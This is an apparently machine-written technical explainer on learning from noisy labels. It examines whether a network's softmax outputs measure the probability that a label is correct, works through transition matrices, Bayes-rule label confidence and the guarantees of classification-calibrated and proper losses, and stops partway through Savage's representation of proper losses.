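# Network output probabilities as confidence in noisy labels, and what calibrated and proper losses guarantee

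## Noisy labels, network outputs and the claim that outputs measure confidence

A classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers come from supervised learning, in which a model learns from a large collection of examples. Each example pairs an input with the name of a class, called its label. Some labels are usually wrong, and researchers call this label noise. A large neural network, given enough training, fits the wrong labels along with the right ones and then classifies new inputs less accurately.

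Many methods for coping with label noise need an estimate of the probability that each example's label is correct. Nobody can observe that probability directly, so researchers often take it from the output of a neural network, which already produces a number between 0 and 1 for every class. The usual justification is based on the loss function, the formula that scores the network's errors during training. It combines a solid mathematical result with much less secure assumptions about labels and training.

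### Where wrong labels come from

Many labels come from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured how often these workers err on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled each of the 50,000 training images. A single worker's answer was wrong for about 18% of the images, and a majority vote of the three cut that to 9%. Choosing a wrong answer whenever any of the three workers gave one raised it to 40%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 finer classes, one worker labelled each image and 40% of the answers were wrong. Workers tended to confuse similar classes, such as snakes with worms and foxes with wolves.

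Other labels come from the web along with the images. Clothing1M, a million shopping photographs labeled from the text around them, has an estimated error rate of 38%. ImageNet, the best-known image recognition benchmark, has a related problem, because the search query that retrieved an image typically determined its label. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had trained annotators recheck the 1,000-class validation set and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class. The true label for a photograph of a desk with a mouse, a keyboard and a phone on it is partly a convention, so the theory below simplifies by giving every input exactly one true class.

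A growing share of labels comes from models. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, used a language model with seven billion parameters to label text without giving it any examples. It mislabelled 19% of news articles and 40% of questions from Yahoo! Answers. Weak supervision, which combines the labels from many crude rules, did worse, mislabelling 44% and 78%. An image-reading model from the same family as the language model mislabelled 76% of a set of medical images. Both models are small, and stronger ones would probably do better.

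Such errors carry over to models trained on the labels. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) reports on a model that learned to find names in text from a language model's labels. Of the names it missed, 79% were in places where the language model had also made an error. A language model also has a probability for every category, which human annotators mostly don't provide, so it is tempting to use these probabilities as well as the top choice. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) examines whether analysts should keep the full set of probabilities.

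### Noise models and the transition matrix

A noise model is an assumption about how true labels turn into observed ones. Let x be the input, Y its true label, ỹ its label in the dataset and K the number of classes. The K × K transition matrix T(x) has a row for each true class and a column for each observed label. The entry T_ij(x) is the probability that an input x of true class i receives label j, so each row sums to 1. Some papers, such as *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), swap rows and columns, so their formulas need transposing to match this convention.

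Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, orders the standard models of label noise by what the error rate may depend on. In the simplest, from Angluin and Laird, every label flips with the same probability. In the K-class version, called symmetric noise, a label stays correct with probability 1 − ε and changes to each of the other K − 1 classes with probability ε/(K − 1).

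Under class-conditional noise, the error rate can depend on the true class but not on the individual image. Trucks may be mislabeled as cars more often than as frogs, but every truck image has the same chance of each error. With two classes, theorists usually require the two error rates to sum to less than 1. At exactly 1, the observed label carries no information about the true class. One of the rates may still exceed one half, and Diochnos notes that this can happen with pseudo-labels, which one model assigns and a later model trains on.

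Under instance-dependent noise, the table changes with the input. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) create this noise in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* by degrading inputs and having a pool of classifiers label the results. As the contrast of one dog photograph drops, the fur, snout and ears fade until the silhouette could be a black cat's. Specks of noise on a handwritten 5 close its gaps and make it look like an 8.

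Instance-dependent noise is the most realistic model, at least for human labels. Wei and colleagues tested whether their crowd labels fit the class-conditional assumption and found that the errors depended on the image as well as its class. Instance-dependent noise is also by far the hardest model to work with. With ten classes, class-conditional noise requires one table of 100 numbers for the whole dataset, while instance-dependent noise requires such a table for every image, and most images have only one label from which to estimate it. This partly explains why class-conditional noise remains the standard assumption.

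The clean posterior η(x) is the vector of probabilities of each true class given the input. These probabilities need not be 0 or 1, because blurred photographs of different animals can look the same. The noisy posterior η̃(x) is the vector of probabilities of each observed label given the input. For example, suppose an ambiguous photograph has clean posterior 0.5 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and annotators label such photographs as follows.

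| True class | Labelled cat | Labelled dog | Labelled fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| dog | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| fox | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The label "dog" can arise by three routes, from a cat, a dog or a fox, and its probability is the sum over them: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.57. The same sum gives 0.35 for "cat" and 0.08 for "fox". In general η̃_j(x) is the sum over i of T_ij(x) η_i(x), or in matrix form

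η̃(x) = T(x)ᵀ η(x),

where the superscript ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The equation holds under all three noise models, which differ only in how freely T may vary.

The Bayes-optimal classifier picks the class with the highest clean posterior probability for each input, and no classifier that sees only x makes fewer errors on average. For the photograph above, it predicts "cat" and is wrong half the time, which is the lowest possible error rate for that input. A classifier that picked the class with the highest noisy posterior probability would predict "dog".

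This reversal occurs even though annotators are right more often than they make any particular mistake, since the largest entry in every row of the table belongs to the correct label. The reversal comes from the ambiguity of the photograph. If it certainly showed a cat, the noisy posterior would equal the first row of the table, and "cat" would have the highest probability, 0.6. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, point out that most earlier theory assumes a certain true class for every input, which rules out such cases.

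### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A classification network ends by computing one number per class, called a logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits into something that looks like a probability distribution by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and fox are 1.61, 1.39 and 0. Their exponentials are about 5, 4 and 1, which sum to about 10, so the output vector p(x) is about (0.50, 0.40, 0.10).

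These numbers happen to be the clean posterior probabilities of the photograph above, but softmax by itself doesn't guarantee that. It turns any logits, even those of a network with random weights, into positive numbers that sum to 1. Any reason to treat the outputs as probabilities of something has to come from training.

The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which for a single example is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the example's label, −ln p_ỹ(x). With the outputs above, the loss is 0.69 if the label is "cat", 0.92 if it is "dog" and 2.30 if it is "fox". Researchers call p_ỹ(x) the network's self-confidence. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) observe in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* that the loss always falls as self-confidence rises, so selecting the examples with the smallest loss is the same as selecting those with the highest self-confidence.

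Training changes the network's weights to lower the average loss. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the output for that class, minus 1 if the class is the label. For our photograph with the label "dog", the slopes are 0.50, −0.60 and 0.10, so a training step pushes the dog logit up and the other two down. This push fades only as the output for "dog" approaches 1, so if this were the only example, the loss would keep driving that output toward 1. If the data held thousands of near-identical photographs, some labelled "cat" and some "dog", they would push the logits in opposite directions and the outputs would settle somewhere in between.

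### What a per-example confidence is for

A trustworthy probability that a given label is correct would have several uses. The simplest is weighting, which multiplies each example's loss by this probability so that doubtful labels affect training less. Filtering removes the doubtful examples altogether. Pickler and colleagues say this can help even when detection is imperfect, because wrong labels often do more harm than the extra data does good. A milder variant drops only the label and keeps the input for training methods that can use unlabelled data. Relabelling replaces the suspect label, either automatically or by sending the example back to a person. Nguyen and colleagues do it gradually, repeatedly mixing a fraction of the network's prediction into the existing label. Another use is in correcting the loss. Forward correction passes the network's clean-class probabilities through T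 before comparing them with the noisy label, and a confidence for each example helps to estimate a separate T(x) for each. Outside training, *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) mentions the decision whether to accept a batch of labels from annotators.

### The claim and its four premises

Berthon, Han and colleagues argue briefly for taking this probability from a network's outputs in the introduction to *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020). To handle instance-dependent noise without restrictive assumptions about T(x), they propose giving each label a confidence score, the probability that the label is correct. They write that when a network does the annotating, these scores are available without extra work, because its softmax layer already supplies them. If a network gives a class probability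 0.9, one expects that class to be true nine times out of ten.

Berthon and colleagues base their argument on two properties of losses. Minimising a classification-calibrated loss leads, roughly, to the most probable class. Minimising a proper composite loss leads, roughly, to the right probabilities once a suitable function has converted the network's raw scores. They argue that when a loss has both properties, the class probability of the assigned label can serve approximately as a measure of confidence in that label. Cross-entropy has both, so they conclude that the outputs of a network trained with it are approximately confidence scores.

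In the passage, Berthon and colleagues describe the softmax layer as estimating the probability that each class is "observed", but then expect the predicted class to be "true" at the stated rate. These probabilities are the same if the network's training labels are all correct. Otherwise, the first is the noisy posterior and the second is the clean posterior. For the label "dog" in the example above, they are 0.57 and 0.40 respectively.

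Spelled out, the argument rests on four premises, and the sections that follow test each of them.

1. The true class probabilities minimise the loss. With unlimited data and a model free to produce any output, the lowest expected loss must go to the outputs that equal the actual class probabilities. Cross-entropy satisfies this. Some of the losses that researchers designed to resist noise do not.

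2. The network learned from suitable labels. These may be the very labels whose truth is in question, or cleaner ones, and the choice decides what the outputs estimate. If the training labels are noisy, the ideal outputs under plain cross-entropy are the noisy posterior, as Feng and colleagues state. If the training labels are all correct, the first premise leads to the clean posterior instead. In their own test on Clothing1M, Berthon and colleagues took the cleaner route and trained the scoring network on a curated subset, a condition that the general argument in their introduction leaves out.

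3. The trained network is close to the minimiser. The mathematics concerns unlimited data, whereas a real training set usually holds one label for each input, and a large network can memorise all of them. Feng and colleagues show where this ends under plain cross-entropy: the network gives every recorded label probability 1, whether it is right or wrong.

4. The class probability of the given label is the probability that this label is correct. The network computes its output from the input alone. The label is a further piece of evidence, because somebody, or some program, looked at the input and chose it. If a careful expert and a careless worker both label the photograph "dog", the expert's label is more likely to be correct, yet the class probability of "dog" given the photograph is 0.40 in both cases.

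## The probability that a label is correct, and two probabilities confused with it

What sets the expert's label apart from the careless worker's is the label confidence,

r(x, ỹ) = P(Y = ỹ | x, ỹ),

the probability that the true label equals the observed one, given the input and also given that somebody chose this label for it. Berthon and colleagues define their confidence scores by this formula. The softmax outputs that they suggest as a source of such scores equal, at best, the clean posterior η_ỹ(x) or the noisy posterior η̃_ỹ(x), and both can be far from r.

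### From flip rates to label confidence

Bayes' rule connects the three probabilities. For an input to carry the label k correctly, its true class has to be k, which has probability η_k(x), and the labeller has to record that class as k, which has probability T_kk(x). Dividing the product by the total probability of the label k gives

r(x, k) = T_kk(x) η_k(x) / η̃_k(x).

For the ambiguous photograph and the annotators of the previous section, the formula adds a third number for each possible label:

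| Observed label | Clean posterior | Noisy posterior | Label confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| dog | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| fox | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

A network that had learned the noisy posterior perfectly would give "fox" a probability of 0.08 for this photograph. Yet a fox label on it is certain to be correct, because these annotators never mistake a cat or a dog for a fox. "Dog" has the highest output probability, but a dog label is the least likely of the three to be correct.

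The same gap appears in a simpler case, with two classes and symmetric noise. Suppose 100 inputs have clean posterior 0.7 for class 1 and 0.3 for class 0, and each label flips with probability 0.2. Of the 70 inputs in class 1, 56 keep the label 1 and 14 get the label 0. Of the 30 in class 0, 24 keep the label 0 and 6 get the label 1. The label 1 is therefore correct on 56 of the 62 inputs that have it, so r = 0.90, and the label 0 is correct on 24 of 38, so r = 0.63.

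The second figure matters more for anyone cleaning a dataset. The ideal network gives the label 0 a probability of 0.38, but the label is still more likely right than wrong. Discarding every label that scores below one half would remove 38 labels, only 14 of them wrong. Over all 100 inputs, the network's output for the observed label averages 0.53, while 80 of the labels are right. The output measures how common a label is on such inputs, and a rare label can still be reliable if labellers seldom make the mistake that would produce it.

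The flip rate is also easy to confuse with the probability that a given label has flipped, which *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the posterior noise rate. The posterior noise rate equals 1 − r. The paper's example is a test for a disease that 10% of patients have. The test misses 10% of the cases and gives no false positives, so the flip rate for sick patients is 10%, but only 1 patient in 100 gets a wrong result. That patient is one of the 91 with a negative result, so the posterior noise rate is about 1.1% for a negative result and zero for a positive one.

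Labels can differ in reliability even when the flip rate is the same for everyone. Nagaraj and colleagues list one posterior rate for uniform noise, equal to the flip rate. That is correct as an average over labels, but for a particular label it holds only when the two classes are equally probable. In the example above, the 20% flip rate gave error rates of 10% for one label and 37% for the other.

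They also prove a result that shows why r matters after training. Checking a classifier against noisy labels means counting a mistake wherever the prediction differs from the observed label. With two classes, this judgement is wrong exactly when the label has flipped, whatever the classifier predicts. The expected rate of wrong judgements is therefore again 1 − r, and a better classifier does not lower it.

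### Labellers who see only the input

In the two-class example, the labels are right 80% of the time, but the best possible guess from x alone, which is always "class 1", is right only 70% of the time. The labellers must therefore have information about the true class that x doesn't contain.

Annotators sometimes have information beyond the input they label. A doctor may label an X-ray with the result of a biopsy, and a seller describing a coat has the coat in hand, but a crowd worker looking at a small photograph has only the photograph. Toner and Storkey (2023), in *Label Noise*, object that the usual formulation makes the noisy label depend on a clean label, which a real annotator may never see.

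Suppose, then, that the labeller sees only x. Once x is fixed, the true class has no further influence on the label, so ỹ and Y are independent given x. In terms of the transition matrix, every row of T(x) is the same: the labeller assigns label k with probability η̃_k(x) whether the truth is a cat, a dog or a fox. In particular T_kk(x) = η̃_k(x), the noisy posterior cancels from the formula, and

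r(x, k) = η_k(x).

This is the case in which the fourth premise, that the class probability of the given label is the probability that the label is correct, holds exactly for the clean posterior. The class probability from a network that has learned the noisy posterior still differs from the probability that the label is correct.

Under this assumption, the labellers in the two-class example assign label 1 to 62% of the inputs without any knowledge beyond x. Label 1 is then right with probability 0.70 and label 0 with probability 0.30, so 55% of the labels are right overall, down from 80%. The clean and noisy posteriors are the same as before, so even unlimited data and perfect knowledge of both would not show which situation a dataset is in. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the labellers' errors depend on the truth, and that information has to come from another source, such as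 a sample of inputs with both the observed and the true label.

The same substitution causes errors in the method that Berthon and colleagues base on confidence scores. They rearrange Bayes' rule to get the diagonal of the transition matrix, T_kk(x) = r(x, k) η̃_k(x) / η_k(x). Replacing r(x, k) with the clean posterior η_k(x) in effect assumes that the labellers know nothing beyond x, and it reduces the right-hand side to η̃_k(x). In the example with 20% flips, this gives 0.62 and 0.38 for two entries that are both 0.8.

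Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, rely on this independence to estimate the transition matrix from a small set of clean labels. They argue that it is reasonable because noisy labelling processes usually have no access to the true label. One of their experiments satisfies the assumption because they drew the noisy labels at random from the softened outputs of networks trained briefly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These labels were right 40% and 7% of the time, respectively. In their other experiments, as in most synthetic benchmarks, they flipped the true labels at random with fixed probabilities, which breaks the assumption wherever classes overlap.

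Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that their method worked anyway because each image in those datasets has, to a close approximation, one true class. They prove that independence follows when x completely determines Y, because the label then cannot depend on Y beyond its dependence on x. The clean posterior and r then both equal 1 for the right label and 0 for any wrong one.

This makes the premise true but hard to use, because only a perfect reader of x would know which labels get the 1. A real network is unsure about many photographs that people recognise at once. Suppose such a network gives 0.7 for class 1 to 100 photographs, and 70 of them really are class 1. If people label them and get a fifth of each class wrong, the counts are those worked out above, with 56 of the 62 class 1 labels right and 24 of the 38 others. The person sees the whole photograph, while the network's output is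 a crude summary of it, so the label adds information to the output even though it adds none to the photograph. This seems the better way to read the symmetric-noise example for most human labels, in which case the output understates how far to trust them.

### What counts as correct when classes overlap

All of this assumes that each input has one true label, even when the input could belong to either class. That is reasonable for the patient with an unclear X-ray, who either has the disease or doesn't, but more doubtful for a photograph with several objects in it or a sentence that people read in two ways. For text of this kind, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) marks an item as ambiguous when annotators judged more than one class valid, and examines labelling errors under alternative assumptions about the ground truth.

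George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, consider an input that belongs to one class with probability 99% and to another with probability 1%, and ask whether it is mislabelled if its label is the second class. They choose a threshold and call an example mislabelled when the clean posterior of its label falls below it. They then look for scores that rank examples by that posterior. On this definition, neither label is wrong for an input split evenly between two classes, and the clean posterior is the quantity to estimate.

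Label confidence depends on the labeller. If a careful laboratory flips one label in a thousand, its label for the 1% class is correct with probability 0.91. With 20% flips, that probability falls to 0.04. George and colleagues would treat both as mislabelled at any threshold above 1%. They defend this for filtering, where the aim is usually to recover the majority class, but concede that it may be unsuitable where predictions for under-represented cases matter. Their definition measures how typical a label is for its input, whereas r is the probability that the label is true.

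Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) separate the two in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* by using "noise" only for uncertainty that the labelling process adds on top of class overlap. Their theory requires the two flip rates at each input to sum to less than 1. When classes overlap and the labeller sees only x, the rates sum to exactly 1, so the theory does not cover the only case in which the fourth premise holds non-trivially.

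Toner and Storkey instead treat the transition matrix as only a link between the clean class distribution and the noisy one. They see no reason for that link to be linear, since a labeller may make few errors on typical members of a class and many more on inputs whose clean class distribution is spread out. Their view involves two distributions over classes but does not pair a particular true label with a particular observed one, so r is undefined until someone specifies the pairing.

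### Ranking labels by the network's output

Many cleaning methods don't need r itself. They need to know which labels are the least likely to be right, so it would be enough if r rose and fell with the network's output. Under symmetric noise it does. With K classes and flip rate ε, the noisy posterior is a straight-line function of the clean one:

η̃_k = a + b η_k, where a = ε/(K − 1) and b = 1 − εK/(K − 1).

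Solving for η_k and substituting into the formula for r gives

r = ((1 − ε)/b) × (1 − a/η̃_k).

When b is positive, meaning ε is below (K − 1)/K, r rises with η̃_k because a/η̃_k shrinks. So sorting labels by an ideal network's output sorts them by their probability of being correct, even across different inputs and different labels.

The output above which a label is more likely right than wrong depends on the number of classes. With 20% flips, this threshold is 0.32 for two classes and 0.043 for ten. With ten classes, a label to which the network gives 0.10 is right with probability 0.80, so a low output does not necessarily mean that the label is probably wrong.

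Asymmetric noise weakens the result. For two classes with different flip rates, *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives a similar straight line with a separate constant for each class, so the ranking holds among inputs with the same label but not necessarily across labels. With three or more classes, the ranking can fail even among inputs with the same label, because the probability that the label is correct also depends on which other class is likely. In the cat, dog and fox example, a photograph that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog gets an output of 0.65 for "dog", and that label is correct with probability 0.69. A photograph that is 60% likely to be a dog and 40% likely to be a fox gets a lower output for "dog", 0.58, but the label is correct with probability 0.93, because the annotators mistake foxes for dogs much less often than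 they mistake cats for dogs.

Once the flip rate varies with the input, the ranking can fail with only two classes and equal flip rates in both directions. Compare two inputs that both carry the label 1:

| Clean posterior | Flip rate | Noisy posterior | Label confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40% | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| 0.65 | 10% | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The second input has the higher output, but its label is less likely to be correct. Heavy noise has pulled the first input's output towards one half, so a method that removes the lowest-scoring labels first would remove its label before the second's. The differences here are small, but a hard-to-read region of a dataset could hold thousands of such inputs.

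Menon and colleagues show that a clean posterior above t corresponds to a noisy posterior above t + f(1 − 2t), where f is the flip rate at that input. At t = 0.5 the flip rate drops out, so the most probable class stays the same. At t = 0.9 the noisy threshold is 0.74 for 20% flips and 0.58 for 40%. For any t other than 0.5, choosing the right cut-off on the output therefore requires knowing f at each input. In one of their counterexamples, the flip rate is half the clean posterior, so the noisy posterior rises until the clean posterior reaches 0.75 and then falls.

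They also prove that the noisy posterior keeps the order of the clean one if errors become more frequent towards the boundary where both classes are equally likely. When the two flip rates differ, a further condition restricts how the difference between them changes. This is a plausible model of human error, but the order it preserves is that of the clean posterior, not of r. Suppose one input has a clean posterior of 0.10 and a 1% flip rate, another has a clean posterior of 0.45 and a 40% flip rate, and both carry the label 1. The noisy posteriors are 0.11 and 0.49, in the same order as the clean ones. The label confidences are 0.92 and 0.55, in the opposite order, because a labeller who hardly ever errs on the first kind of input probably had a reason for the surprising label. Checking labels in order of increasing clean posterior, even if it were estimated perfectly, would therefore start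 with the label that is more likely to be correct.

### The probability of every possible true class

When a label looks doubtful, the next thing to ask is which class is the true one. The same use of Bayes' rule gives a probability for each candidate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification*, call this the reverse posterior and use it as an extra training signal. For an input with observed label k,

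q_j = p_j T_jk / (p_1 T_1k + … + p_K T_Kk),

where p is the network's estimate of the clean posterior. If p and T are both exact, q_k is the label confidence r, and the other entries divide the remaining 1 − r among the alternatives.

For the ambiguous photograph with the label "dog", the products p_j T_jk are 0.20 for cat, 0.36 for dog and 0.01 for fox. Dividing by their sum, 0.57, gives 0.35, 0.63 and 0.02. The network's output alone gives "cat" the highest probability, but taking the label into account makes "dog" the most probable class.

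The reverse posterior favours another class j over the given label k when p_j T_jk exceeds p_k T_kk. Since the ratio of two softmax outputs depends only on the difference between their logits z, the condition becomes

z_j − z_k > log(T_kk / T_jk).

The right-hand side is how far the network's log-probability for j must exceed its log-probability for the label before j outweighs the label. For "dog" against "cat" it is log(0.9/0.4), so the network would have to give "cat" at least 2.25 times the probability of "dog". Under symmetric noise the required ratio is (1 − ε)(K − 1)/ε. At 20% noise, this is 36 with ten classes and 396 with 100 classes. At 80% noise with ten classes, it is 2.25.

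The ratio is large because symmetric noise spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes. For any given input, each particular wrong label appears with probability 0.022, while the correct label appears with probability 0.8. Even if a network gives "truck" 12 times the probability of the observed label "frog" (0.60 against 0.05), "frog" is still more likely to be the true class.

With symmetric noise, the class with the highest reverse posterior is either the label or the network's first choice. With asymmetric noise, it can be a class that neither the network nor the annotator picked. Suppose the network gives 0.30 to cat, 0.05 to dog and 0.65 to fox, and the annotator's label is "dog". The reverse posterior is 0.52 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.28 for fox. Cat overtakes fox because these annotators label 40% of cats as dogs but only 10% of foxes.

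All of these figures depend on T, which analysts usually have to estimate, often from the outputs of another network. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* describes such outputs as highly unreliable estimates of the class probabilities. Moderate errors in T have a fairly small effect on the comparison between two classes. Zhang and colleagues show that if both entries of T are within 20% of their true values, the required ratio is off by a factor of at most 1.5.

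A wrong assumption about what the labeller knew causes a much larger error. If the labeller saw only x, every row of T(x) is the same and T_kk/T_jk equals 1, so any class that is more probable than the given label before the label is observed remains more probable afterwards. With ten classes and 20% symmetric noise, that class would need to start out more than 36 times as probable as the given label.

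## What classification-calibrated and proper composite losses guarantee

Every formula for label confidence in the previous section starts from a posterior, which a network can supply only if training brings its outputs close to that posterior. Berthon and colleagues base the first premise, that the true class probabilities minimise the loss, on cross-entropy being both classification-calibrated and proper. Some losses are classification-calibrated but not proper, and these are of little use for measuring confidence.

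To keep the notation simple, we assume for now that every label is correct, so η describes both the observed and the true labels. When some labels are wrong, the same results hold with the noisy posterior η̃ in place of η.

### Classification calibration and the hinge loss

In two-class classification, a model can output a score s for each input and predict the label +1 when s is positive and −1 when it is negative. Ideally, training would minimise the number of mistakes, but that count jumps when a score changes sign, and for many kinds of model nobody knows how to minimise it efficiently. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss φ(ys), where y is the true label. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−ys)), is cross-entropy for two classes. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys), is used in support vector machines and is zero when ys is at least 1.

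Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, and Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when a low surrogate loss brings a low error rate. They consider one input at a time. If class +1 has probability η there, the score s has the expected loss

C(η, s) = η φ(s) + (1 − η) φ(−s),

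known as the pointwise conditional risk. An unrestricted model can choose s separately for every input, so minimising the average loss means minimising C at each one. Let H(η) be the lowest value of C over all scores, and H⁻(η) the lowest value over scores with the wrong sign, counting zero as wrong. Bartlett and colleagues call the loss classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) is greater than H(η) for every η other than one half, so that a wrong decision always costs something extra.

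The hinge loss is classification-calibrated. When η is between one half and 1, its conditional risk is 1 − (2η − 1)s for scores from −1 to 1, which falls as s rises. Past s = 1 the risk rises, because examples of class −1 keep adding to the loss. The best score is therefore exactly 1 for every such η. With the logistic loss, the best score is ln(η/(1 − η)), which changes with η.

| Probability of class +1 | Best hinge score | Best logistic score |
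|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 4.60 |

An ideal support vector machine gives the same score to an input whose label is nearly a coin toss and to one whose label is nearly certain. Zhang concludes that its outputs cluster at ±1 and carry no reliable information about probability. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) tabulates eight losses whose minimisers all have the same sign. Only three, including the logistic and squared losses, allow η to be recovered from the minimiser. The other five are the hinge loss and four symmetric losses, a family that tolerates some kinds of label noise.

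Bartlett and colleagues show that a convex loss, one whose graph never curves downwards, is classification-calibrated exactly when it has a derivative at zero and that derivative is negative. This is because the slope of C at s = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0), so a small step towards the correct side lowers C. A kink at zero can break this property. They give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2m) when the product m = ys is negative and e^(−m) when it is positive. This loss is strictly convex and always decreasing, but for every η between one third and two thirds its best score is exactly 0. Inputs with η = 0.4 and η = 0.6 then get the same score, which does not show which class is more likely.

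### From excess loss to excess errors

A real model never reaches the minimum exactly, so the definition would be of limited use if it covered only perfect minimisers. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, for any classifier,

ψ(excess error rate) ≤ excess surrogate loss,

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest achievable value and ψ is a function that depends only on the loss. If the loss is classification-calibrated, ψ is zero only at zero, so driving the excess loss to zero drives the excess errors to zero. If it isn't, they construct a distribution on which the loss reaches its minimum while the error rate stays too high. Classification calibration is therefore the weakest condition that makes a surrogate safe for making decisions.

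The proof considers each input separately. Suppose class +1 has probability η = 0.7 at some input, but the model predicts −1. It will be wrong 70% of the time instead of 30%, an excess error of 0.4. Its expected hinge loss is at least 1, while the minimum is 0.6, so its excess loss is at least 0.4. For the hinge loss, the smallest excess loss from predicting the less likely class always equals the excess error, so ψ(θ) = θ, and an average excess loss of 0.02 allows at most two percentage points of extra errors.

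Under the logistic loss, the same wrong decision adds much less loss. The lowest loss on the wrong side is ln 2 = 0.693, at a score of 0, and the overall minimum is 0.611, so an excess error rate of 0.4 can come with an excess loss of only 0.08. In general, the excess error rate is at most the square root of twice the excess loss, a bound that Zhang's constants also give. An excess loss of 0.02 therefore allows up to 20 percentage points of extra errors. The two losses have different scales, so these figures are not directly comparable, but the hinge loss gives a good guarantee on decisions while discarding the probabilities.

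Both bounds are for two classes. The idea carries over to more classes, but a loss that works for two may not extend well. For example, researchers have proposed several multiclass versions of the hinge loss, and only some lead to the most probable class (Reid, Williamson and Sun, 2012, *The Convexity and Design of Composite Multiclass Losses*). *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (2016) notes that when the model family doesn't contain the best possible classifier, there is no comparably neat way to turn a bound on the loss into a bound on the errors.

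The word "calibrated" has three meanings that are easily confused. Classification calibration is a property of a loss function, while probability calibration is a property of a model's outputs, meaning that 80% of the cases given 0.8 turn out true. The hinge loss is classification-calibrated, yet the scores it produces are not probabilities. Some papers on training theory also call a model calibrated when its output approaches the true class probability for nearly every input, which is much stronger than matching frequencies on average. Cross-entropy is classification-calibrated, but that alone does not mean that a network's 0.9 predictions are right nine times out of ten.

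### Why cross-entropy is strictly proper

A loss on a vector of predicted probabilities p is strictly proper if its expected value is lowest only at the true class probabilities. Without "strictly", the requirement is very weak. Even a constant loss is proper, because every prediction minimises it, including the true probabilities.

For cross-entropy, the proof takes a few lines. If the true probabilities are η, the label is class k with probability η_k and the loss is then −ln p_k. The expected loss is −Σ η_k ln p_k. Adding and subtracting Σ η_k ln η_k splits it in two:

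expected loss = −Σ η_k ln η_k + Σ η_k ln(η_k / p_k).

The first sum is the entropy of η, which measures how unpredictable the label is and doesn't depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from η to p. Because ln u ≤ u − 1, with equality only at u = 1, setting u = p_k/η_k, weighting by η_k and summing over the classes that can occur gives Σ η_k ln(p_k/η_k) ≤ Σ (p_k − η_k) ≤ 0. The left side is the negative of the divergence, so the divergence is at least zero, and it equals zero only when p_k = η_k for every class. The expected loss therefore has a single minimum, at p = η, where it equals the entropy.

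Suppose class 1 has probability 0.7 and the network outputs 0.9. The expected loss is −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 = 0.765 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy is 0.611, and the remaining 0.154 is the divergence.

| Output for class 1 | Expected cross-entropy | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.60 | 0.632 | 0.022 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.639 | 0.028 |
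| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.778 |

The loss is quite flat near the true probability, where an output that is off by 0.1 in either direction adds less than 0.03. The loss rises steeply only as the output approaches 0 or 1.

Like cross-entropy, the Brier score is strictly proper. It is half the squared distance between the output vector and the vector with a 1 for the label and 0 elsewhere. Bao and Takatsu (2024) show in *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* that its excess is half the squared distance between p and η. They also recall that, with at least three classes, cross-entropy is the only proper loss that depends only on the probability given to the observed label. Ranking examples by Brier score is therefore not the same as ranking them by self-confidence. For example, if the first class is the label, the outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both have a self-confidence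 of 0.5, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.19.

### Savage's representation

All proper losses have the same underlying form, which the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1971. With two classes, let q be the output for class 1 and let H(η) again be the lowest possible expected loss when the true probability is η. For any proper loss, H is a concave function, meaning one that never curves upwards, and the expected loss of the output q is

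L(η, q) = H(q) + (η − q) H′(q).

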